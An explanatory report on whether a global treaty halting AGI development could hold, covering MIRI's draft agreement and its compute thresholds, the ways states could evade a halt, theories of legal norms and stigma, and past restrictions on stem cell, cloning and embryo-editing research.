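# Could a global halt on building AGI hold, and how far could social pressure sustain it?

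## What would a halt forbid, and what would it have to survive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies say they are trying to build such systems, and many researchers and some of the companies' leaders think there is a real chance that the attempt ends in human extinction. Since 2023, campaigners and policy researchers have drafted international agreements to stop these efforts. They use "halt" to mean a binding stop to work meant to produce AGI or superintelligence, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold.

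No government has adopted a halt on building AGI. People who study the idea disagree about whether a halt could last and how much of its enforcement could rely on social disapproval. In social science, a norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group should do, which the group upholds by approving and disapproving. Stigma is disapproval of a person or institution for taking part in something. For example, a scientist who fabricates data may not be breaking any law, but journals stop accepting her papers and colleagues stop answering her letters.

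### A halt, a slower pace and a promise

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Pacing and a halt were both in the news in September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments towards a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for more practical solutions. Some legislators wanted an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes one that would make the American ban permanent and create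 a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Usage of these terms varies. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, counts a pause as one form of pacing. The distinction between pausing and pacing is still worth keeping, because a developer who only slows down eventually reaches AGI.

A halt's reach also depends on who promises it. A company's pledge binds no other company, and its directors can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. A national ban has the force of law but applies only within that country's borders. A treaty binds states, and each state must then bind the companies, universities and armed forces on its territory. The public appeal most directly relevant to a treaty is the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study, some 68,000 people signed it. They asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence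 that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025, its governance researchers drafted the legal text of a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

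Article I bars states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so the ban also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so in practice this kind of ban on superintelligence is also a halt on AGI.

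The main lever is compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed techniques |
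| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper line is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute as the line allows. By then, between 50 and 100 models had crossed 10²⁴, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 had passed 10²⁵. People could keep using all these models under supervision, but nobody could train a larger successor.

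The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI, unmonitored. Scher and colleagues based this limit on what an individual might plausibly own. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the set to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At half their theoretical speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a cheat would reach the upper one only very slowly.

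Most of the other articles provide ways to check that states keep to these limits. Article V gives states 120 days to bring every larger cluster into declared sites, because a cap on training means little if nobody knows where the chips are. Article VI extends supervision to chip factories, and Article VII to what the chips are doing. Articles IX and X provide for interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. A technical body keeps the definitions in Article II up to date and, under Article XIII, tests the models that states declare. Complaints must be answered within five days under Article XI. If a project will not stop, Article XII allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Articles XIV and XV cover amendment and withdrawal, and the agreement has no end date.

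Article III creates an Executive Council to oversee all this. At first, its only members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, set the same compute limits but had a fifteen-member council that decided most matters by majority vote. The newer arrangement reflects the distribution of power in AI, but it also lets either country block any decision, including an inspection of its own sites.

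### Why the draft restricts research as well as chips

A cap on compute would not by itself stop AI from improving, so it is closer to pacing than to a halt. Finke (2026) says of his own proposal, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that developers would keep finding better data and algorithms under the cap.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside current machine learning might need few specialised chips.

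Article VIII therefore restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. States must also not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, among other activities. These activities cover much of what a university does. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long to stop a project from being split across several countries.

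The best-known forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a moratorium above the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upwards, and a separate ban on AGI and superintelligence by name. It had no research ban, but a yearly conference in Geneva would lower the cap as algorithms improved. States would negotiate an enforcement agency later. The draft was harsher than MIRI's on existing systems because it prohibited possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on the market. Miotti has not softened his position since, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) he tells governments not to wait for another warning.

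### Why "AGI" is hard to ban

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024) asked how a statute would define AGI, or "trying to write an AGI", and wondered whether this problem was fatal. AGI is hard to define in law because the word names an outcome. Whether a system can do most intellectual work becomes clear only once the system exists, and by then the ban has failed. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (September 2025) argues that a law prohibiting whatever might cause extinction could not be applied until after the extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Nuclear agreements avoid this problem by regulating measurable steps toward a weapon, such as the possession of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium.

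The MIRI draft has the same weakness in its definitions, but it includes a provision that addresses it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no court could test in advance. The next clause presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the compute limits is aiming at superintelligence, so a prosecutor would need to prove only that the run was unauthorised and exceeded those limits.

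The lawyer dislikes compute caps, expecting company counsel to find grey areas that let clients build forbidden systems lawfully, and prefers thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help or deceiving people systematically. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate by ability, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That seems decisive for a halt, even if not for ordinary safety regulation, because abilities can be tested only once the dangerous system exists. This is a milder form of the problem the lawyer set out to fix. The lawyer's own nuclear examples are also mostly quantities of material, and compute is more like those than like a behavioural test. Companies could still game a compute cap, which the draft addresses by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold at once, for thirty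 days, before the Council has to agree.

No numerical threshold defines forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might police the MIRI rules, leaves open where the boundary should lie. Under the draft, a committee of state representatives would set that boundary and keep revising it. Researchers' shared sense of what is out of bounds would matter more here than in any other part of a halt.

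### How a halt can fail

The simplest way a halt could fail is for a state to refuse to join. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. India, Pakistan and Israel similarly never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

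A party can also sign and then cheat in secret. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the key issue for any moratorium is whether outsiders could verify compliance and whether states would accept the monitoring this requires.

In an open breakout, a government stops pretending to comply and races to build AGI before other countries can respond. This is easy to detect, so the main concern is how much time the others have to act. The MIRI draft accepts some of this risk by allowing chips and chip factories to remain. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled both, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

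Support can also fade, as it has for the Paris climate agreement. No party cheated in secret and hardly any withdrew, but by September 2025 only 57 of 194 had filed the national plans due that February, according to Finke's figures.

All four cases assume that governments decide. A private group that no government controls is not party to a treaty, and the treaty can reach it only if the state where it operates is able and willing to act. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that prohibition may drive a technology underground or offshore. With today's methods, a frontier project, meaning one at the level of the most capable systems of its time, needs too many chips to hide easily in a warehouse. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

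### Robust for how long?

A halt could be worthwhile even if it were temporary. Researchers could use the delay to work out how to control AGI, and governments could use it to prepare for mass unemployment or misuse. Scher and colleagues want to be prepared for a halt lasting decades, but they allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension. A halt is robust if it survives refusal, secret and open violation, and loss of support, whether it lasts eighteen months or thirty years.

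In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Two rival countries pause when one is six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. As the warning time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than a country gains from the deal. In Gan's worked example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day.

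Gan says the inputs are assumptions, so the dates are worth little as forecasts. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, and it depends on a choice that negotiators could make differently. Article VI of the MIRI draft allows the Council to cap yearly chip production to stop capacity from accumulating, which would push Gan's dates back.

### The two claims

Supporters of a treaty say that it would change what people are willing to work on. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Once the work is illegal and shameful, grants, students and colleagues' respect go to other work. Most forbidden projects would then never find enough staff to start, so inspectors would have few to look for. A clear ban might even come as a relief to some researchers.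 tsvibt suggests that those who feel locked in a race could use it to get out together.

The reply is that a single exception is enough to defeat a halt. A norm that persuades ninety-nine laboratories in a hundred is very successful by the usual standards, but the hundredth can still build AGI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several such failures, but Scher and colleagues do not think a halt could survive any. Although they place great hope in law and social norms, they write that a breakout to superintelligence, by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

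## How could a treaty change what universities, funders, students and colleagues do?

An AGI project needs trained people, money, chips and somewhere to work, and almost all of these come from people who could refuse. The case for relying on social pressure is that a treaty would make them more likely to do so. When governments sign a treaty against building AGI, they declare that the work is wrong, and researchers, deans and investors know that everyone around them has heard this too. They would then be embarrassed to help and could safely refuse. If enough of them refuse, the project runs short of something essential before any inspector arrives.

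### How a law can work without punishing anyone

Legal scholars call the first step the expressive function of law. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) defines this as using law to make statements rather than to control behaviour directly. Sunstein discusses, among other uses, correcting norms that all or most people already dislike. This may apply to part of AI research, where people who feel locked in a race may each wish that everybody would stop, but keep going because the others do.

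In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), Sunstein argues that social arrangements are often more fragile than they look, because people may have little allegiance to the norms behind them. If so, the prestige of building AGI could disappear quickly, but so could a new stigma against building it if researchers had only been going along with it.

In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the law professor Richard McAdams describes two ways in which law works expressively, by giving people information and by helping them coordinate. A smoking ban may reveal that more people disapprove of smoking than a smoker had thought, so he expects more confrontations and puts the cigarette out. A driver would obey a one-way sign even without police, because she sees the sign, knows that other drivers see it, and expects a collision if she ignores it. McAdams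 and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, describe the result of this coordination as self-fulfilling expectations, and warn that the effect is extremely difficult to test in the field.

The one-way sign depends on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose most members of a laboratory privately think the work should stop, but each believes the others are keen to continue. A confidential letter telling each of them the truth would help only a little, since nobody could be sure the others had received one. A treaty that governments sign in public removes that doubt. Professors then have to explain why they agree to supervise an AGI project, rather than why they decline.

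Some supporters of a ban think it would slow the work even if people could evade it. Researchers generally want to work on ideas they can publish, and they want their society to see their work as good, or at least harmless. A law against hiring someone to make AGI would make both harder, even if prosecutors could rarely prove a case.

This is a plausible account of the typical researcher, but McAdams acknowledges a limit. In a quarrel over smoking, the theory works when both people regard an altercation as the worst outcome, but some people enjoy a shouting match, and the law needs sanctions or legitimacy to influence them. The comparison with traffic is also weaker for AGI, because a driver who ignores the sign expects to get hurt, while someone who believes his own system is safe expects no harm from building it. Wider compliance with the treaty makes building look even safer to him, since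 fewer others are doing it.

### What each group could withhold

A university could refuse a project at several points. Its ethics board could turn the project down, but such boards mostly review research on people and animals, and training a model usually involves neither, so somebody would first have to widen their remit. The university's lawyers would probably act sooner, because once a state had written the MIRI draft's research ban into national law, a university that housed a project would risk prosecution and the loss of its public grants. Appointments committees would work more slowly, by passing over candidates whose record consisted of forbidden work. The builder would lose premises, shared computing clusters and a respectable name to recruit under. The legal route is more reliable than those that depend on conviction, because a lawyer can advise a university to refuse a project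 without believing that AGI is dangerous.

Public funders can attach conditions to their grants. If one laboratory's breach puts the whole institution's funding at risk, other laboratories there have a reason to object. Private investors matter more at the frontier, because the largest training runs cost far more than research councils pay. Many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco or gambling, and some people who expect a moral backlash against AI think investors could come to avoid AI companies too. They expect that funds refusing to hold an AGI laboratory would also refuse to hold the conglomerate that owns it, and that the conglomerate would close or sell the laboratory to protect its share price. But other investors may buy the shares if they look underpriced, and tobacco companies still find shareholders. Making AGI development illegal would deter these investors more than moral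 disapproval does, because a company cannot openly earn money from an illegal business.

Journals and conferences can decline papers that would help someone build AGI. Training methods become more efficient each year partly because researchers learn from one another's work, so if open publication stopped, a secret project would have to find its own improvements. Journals now have less to withhold, because frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret. Publication also matters to the researchers a secret project wants to hire, because someone who spends five years on work she can never show has little to offer her next employer.

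Students choose a field partly for its jobs, supervisors and reputation. If they choose fields other than AI, anyone building AGI would lose future staff, but only slowly. A student who picks another subject today might not have joined a frontier team for five years or more, and the people who already have the skills would keep them. Losing students would therefore hardly affect whether a halt holds next year, though it would matter a good deal if the halt is meant to last for decades.

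Colleagues, friends and family can withdraw respect and company from AI researchers. People who can do frontier research can also earn a good living in cybersecurity, games or other software, so disapproval only has to make those jobs look better. It doesn't have to go as far as the most dramatic forecasts, in which parents disown AI researchers and landlords refuse to rent to them. Colleagues also know what a person is working on, and they are more likely to report it if they think the work is evil.

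A large AGI project relies on suppliers of chips, electricity and cloud services, as well as a bank, lawyers, accountants and recruiters. If helping with AGI became as disreputable as helping a trafficker, many of these firms would turn the client away. The effect would depend on how easily the builder could replace these firms. The builder could easily find another caterer, and probably another law firm. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a refusal from them could end the project, but they would more likely refuse because of an export rule than on moral grounds.

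The threat of legal trouble is the main reason these groups would withhold premises, money and chips from AGI projects. Social approval and disapproval matter most for staffing, so the argument for social pressure depends on whether skilled people would leave these projects or never join them.

### Does the treaty or the stigma come first?

Some of the people with the most faith in stigma think it could slow AI without a treaty. They expect outrage over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn the public against the whole field. They think unemployed lawyers, journalists and programmers would have the education and the time to organise. On this view, disapproval usually precedes law. Revulsion at poison gas in the First World War made later bans on chemical weapons fairly easy to agree, and moral objections to human cloning did the same for bans on cloning in the 1990s.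 Similarly, as Americans stopped condemning cannabis, many states legalised it.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe how a norm spreads in three stages, which they call the norm life cycle. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. In the second, which they call a cascade, other governments follow, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to conform, to look legitimate and to think well of themselves. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. The tipping point between the first two stages rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm.

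Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is votes for women. They date the start of the campaign to a conference at Seneca Falls in 1848, and the number of states where women could vote did not reach twenty until 1930. About forty-eight more gave women the vote over the next two decades. The ban on landmines moved much faster, from 60 supporting states in May 1997 to 124 that December. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will, and many never do.

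They take a position between the two views on treaties. In most cases, they think, governments must write a new norm into international rules before it can cascade, because the rules define what counts as a violation and let governments coordinate their disapproval. But women's suffrage spread in much the same way in regions with and without such rules. A treaty against AGI would need support from many governments, most of which would want their voters behind them, so a good deal of disapproval would exist before anyone signed. The treaty would add a date, a definition and common knowledge, but it would not account for the whole change in opinion.

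Finnemore and Sikkink also report that clear, specific norms tend to spread better than vague ones, and that norms against bodily harm to innocent people do especially well when the chain from cause to effect is short. They use this to explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, did not. A norm against AGI only partly meets these criteria. AGI's potential victims are innocent and the harm could be as severe as any, but the chain from a training run to a death is long, and experts dispute it. The norm would also be unclear about which research is forbidden, although a compute limit would be clear.

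Professional training matters in the last stage of a norm's spread. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, and armies train soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. AI researchers share no comparable training and need no licence to practise. A treaty could lead universities to teach the norm against building AGI, but the people who most need to hold it have already left university.

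### How one refusal spreads, or stops

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on the exact mix of people in it. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose each of 100 AI researchers will refuse AGI work once a certain number of others have refused, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever anyone else does. The researcher with a threshold of 1 sees that refusal and joins in. That makes two refusals, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have refused.

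If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else's stayed the same, the first researcher would still refuse, but nobody would follow, because no one else acts on a single refusal. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A pollster would see no difference between the two groups, even though everyone in the original group left the field and only one person in this group did.

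Suppose that a treaty then convinces ten of the other 99 to refuse unconditionally, which moves their thresholds to zero. Eleven people now refuse. Everyone who was waiting for eleven or fewer refusals joins them, which is enough for the next group, and so on until all 100 refuse. This happens whichever ten people the treaty convinces. Convincing one person would be enough here, because the gap is only one person wide. The other nine would matter only if the gap were wider. If the remaining 89 all wanted to see at least twenty refusals, the count would stay at eleven.

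Real groups may be more robust than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that such accidents affect the outcome less when individuals behave slightly randomly. For example, a researcher who was waiting for two refusals might quit early after a quarrel with her manager, and refusals would start spreading again.

The example also reaches 100 only because everyone in it has a threshold that the others can meet. If the last researcher will never refuse, refusal stops spreading at 99. That would be a great success for a campaign against smoking, but for a halt that must not fail even once, it matters a great deal what the hundredth researcher can do alone.

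### What experiments have measured

No experiment has tested the whole chain, but psychologists and sociologists have tested single links. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied whether an official decision changes what people think others believe. Before the American Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, they ran an experiment with 1,673 participants (Princeton University, *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms*, 2017). Some participants read that experts thought a favourable ruling was likely, and others read that experts thought it was unlikely. The expert opinion was fake (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*). Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage and became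 more favourable towards it themselves.

Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the real ruling. Respondents' estimates of public support jumped just after the ruling and were still higher weeks later, but their own opinions did not change. This supports the first link in the argument for a treaty, that an official decision can shift what people take the norm to be, even when their own opinions stay the same.

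A later case complicates this. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans around the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. They did 5,489 interviews with a panel of repeat respondents and 10,107 in separate samples. After the ruling, perceived public support for legal abortion moved in the opposite direction to the court's decision, rising by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 in the separate samples. The court's legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

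Members of the team suggest in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that people may learn the norm less from a ruling than from the public's visible reaction to it. This would explain both cases, since Americans saw celebrations after the 2015 ruling and protests after the 2022 one. If that is right, signing a treaty against AGI would not be enough. The people whose behaviour matters would also have to see a reaction that looked like agreement. If a thousand well-known AI researchers denounced the treaty the morning after it was signed, their juniors might conclude that the profession was against it.

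*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on how a new convention spreads through a group. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, and varied their share of the group.

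In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In all five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. Centola and colleagues say the 25% figure would vary with the setting. Their simulations suggest that people attached to the old convention would need only a slightly larger minority to move them.

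Neither line of research shows much about well-paid experts. The American surveys measured what members of the public thought about one another, not whether anyone turned down a job. In the naming game, nobody had any reason to care which name won, whereas an AI researcher's large salary, shares in the company, years of training and sincere belief that the work will cure diseases may all be reasons to continue.

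The payoffs also differ. In the naming game, as with the one-way sign, a person always does better by matching the others. In a race to AGI, each rival who drops out can make staying in more attractive to the rest. Some researchers would find it easier to refuse to work on AGI as their colleagues refused, but an ambitious founder might find it harder, and neither experiment included anyone in that position.

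### Frontier work has moved out of universities

Much of the argument so far applies better to universities than to the companies that now build frontier AI. These companies don't need a university ethics board to approve a training run. They publish when it suits them and pay far more than a professor earns. The most advanced projects would continue even if every university renounced AGI.

AGI work now happens mainly in companies, as the objection says, but this weakens the case for a treaty less than it seems to, because a treaty would reach companies mainly through law. A large company has known offices, a board, a bank and thousands of employees, so it cannot run an illegal business in the open for long. Governments that meant to enforce the treaty could close its projects directly. Preventing a later, hidden project would be harder, and would depend on who was willing to work on it.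 Its founder would mostly have to recruit former staff of the closed companies. They would need new jobs, so the opinions of new employers and old colleagues would matter more to them than they do now, while they are rich and admired. Universities could help by hiring them for permitted work, such as medical AI.

The objection has more force when applied to social pressure on companies before any treaty. Someone who works and socialises with people who build AGI sees very few refusals, whatever the public thinks. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold is the number of people she knows who must refuse before she will, so a wave of refusals in universities may never reach her. If AI systems take over more of the research, she will also need fewer colleagues who could refuse.

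### When disapproval hardens a group

Stigma can also unite the people it targets. According to Nadler (2017), people's responses to a law depend on their commitments to particular groups as well as on the law's incentives. Even if most of the public sees a treaty as a moral judgment, a group of engineers might see it as an insult from people who do not understand their work.

McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.* describes research by Eric Hehman, who found that legalising same-sex marriage was generally associated with falling anti-gay bias. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court imposed it. Hehman suggests that support in those states had not yet reached a tipping point. The parallel for AI would be a treaty adopted before many AI researchers supported it.

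Programmers have taken pride in defying a law before. When the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software, the exports continued, and some programmers wore the forbidden code on T-shirts. They thought the law was wrong, and the people whose opinion they valued agreed.

People who expect stigma to work argue that researchers in fields such as behavioural genetics or intelligence research have faced hostility for decades, and that those who remain are stubborn and have learned to live with it. AI researchers, they argue, are used to high status and have had no such practice, so many might leave at the first sign of real contempt. This is a reasonable guess about the first year of a stigma. But the same example suggests that the researchers who stayed would be the ones who did not mind the contempt, and they would have fewer doubters around them to slow the work down.

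Whether stigma would leave the world safer depends on how many people an AGI project needs. A project that needs two thousand specialists cannot continue with only the few who ignore the stigma, but one that needs twenty might, and it would have lost the colleagues most likely to raise an alarm. Sunstein argues that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. By that standard, a treaty that relied on stigma would need some way to keep the remaining projects large or to find the small ones.

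## Has such pressure kept scientists from doing what they could do?

In fields other than AI, funders, universities and colleagues have tried several times to keep scientists from work they could do, or at least begin. Four cases are recent and well recorded: research on embryonic stem cells, the making of cloned or gene-edited babies, experiments on dimming sunlight, and plans to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. The pressure worked much better in some cases than in others.

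### Embryonic stem cells

A stem cell can renew itself and turn into more specialised cells. Stem cells from human embryos can become any of the body's 200 or so cell types, so biologists hoped to use them to study disease and replace damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The method destroyed embryos, which opponents of abortion thought was wrong. Congress had already barred federal money from research that destroyed embryos, and a biotechnology company, Geron, had paid for Thomson's work.

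In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but would not pay anyone to create or study new ones. Scientists could still do both with private or state money. Because nobody risked prison, the policy is a fairly good test of what happens when one very large funder withholds support on moral grounds.

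Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations. They took 16 papers that founded the field and counted how many later papers cited them each year up to 2007, separating citations by American authors from the rest. Researchers who build on a founding paper nearly always cite it, so the count tracks the amount of follow-up research.

The American share might have fallen anyway, because other countries were catching up in science. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also grew out of an American breakthrough in 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the Bush policy did not affect it, and researchers could not easily switch between the two fields. If the American share fell more in stem cell research than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

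American research did fall further behind. Over the whole period, its output was 35 to 40% below the expected level. The gap was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a gap.

The August announcement can't explain much of the fall in 2001, because a project usually takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues think researchers may have been put off by uncertainty after the 2000 election about whether the new administration would fund this work at all. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. American embryonic work clearly fell behind only in 2002 and 2003 when compared with research on animal and adult stem cells. Furman and colleagues trust that comparison less, because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell and could switch between them.

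The recovery came mostly from scientists who could find other funding or foreign partners. At the 25 leading American universities, output fell by about a third on average but returned almost to normal after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and only partly recovered. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work in separate laboratories so that no federal money supported it. Other Americans found partners in countries with looser rules. Papers by mixed American and foreign teams dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

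So the refusal of federal money slowed the field for about three years, and slowed the poorer institutions most. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop AGI in the same way, because the organisations closest to AGI are among the best funded.

California shows how one funder can fill the gap that another leaves. In 2004, its voters agreed to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, which CalMatters' *Proposition 14* describes as filling the void in federal funding. The first grants followed in 2006. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* reports that in 2012 and 2013, 42% of American papers related to human embryonic stem cells had a Californian author, compared with 18% of cancer papers.

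This money cannot explain the start of the recovery, because most of it arrived later. But a moral objection in Washington had helped to create a large new source of money for the field, which may have done more than replace missing federal funding. From 2007, six states together spent more each year on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government did. Aaron Levine's study of their grants, described in Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2010), found that only a fairly small part of the work was clearly ineligible for federal funding. He also thought the state programmes had drawn many scientists into stem cell research.

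President Obama lifted the limits in 2009, but CIRM, the Californian agency that grew out of the dispute, still funds research. In June 2026 it approved a research budget of $662 million, the largest in its history (CIRM, 2026). Federal policy tightened again in January 2026, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it asked whether scientists still needed them. NIH (2026) left the 503 lines already approved in use and pointed to alternatives such as induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make from ordinary adult cells. Demand for new lines had already fallen, and the NIH had approved none since December 2023. The ISSCR, an international society of nearly 5,000 stem cell researchers and others in the field, urged the NIH to keep funding embryonic work. If scientists eventually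 stop using embryos, it will probably be more because they have a good substitute than because of the limits of 2001.

### Cloned babies and edited babies

In 1996, researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries soon banned cloning to produce a baby, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. There is still no confirmed human clone. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never offered proof.

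Human cloning may well be possible. In 2018, Chinese researchers reported two live births of cloned monkeys from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. A team that tried this with people would need many egg donors and surrogates, and would have to expect miscarriages and sick babies. Most doctors would refuse to take part even where no law stopped them. The US Congress never passed a ban, although some states did and the drug regulator claims authority over any attempt.

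Scientists have refrained from cloning people for thirty years, but hardly anyone wants a cloned child. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm, which are cheaper and much safer. A cloning clinic would take a great legal and medical risk to serve very few customers.

More people want to edit the DNA of embryos, because it might spare a child a serious inherited disease. The changes would pass to later generations, and so would any mistakes. In 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Scientific consensus and regulations in much of the world already prohibited such changes, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The Chinese government ordered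 He's team to stop on 29 November 2018, after the twins were born.

Many people could have raised the alarm sooner. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist He Jiankui had hired later listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before it became public. Several were American scientists. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and asked not to be kept informed. *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* (Williams) notes a later report that Michael Deem of Rice University, who supervised He's doctorate, regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

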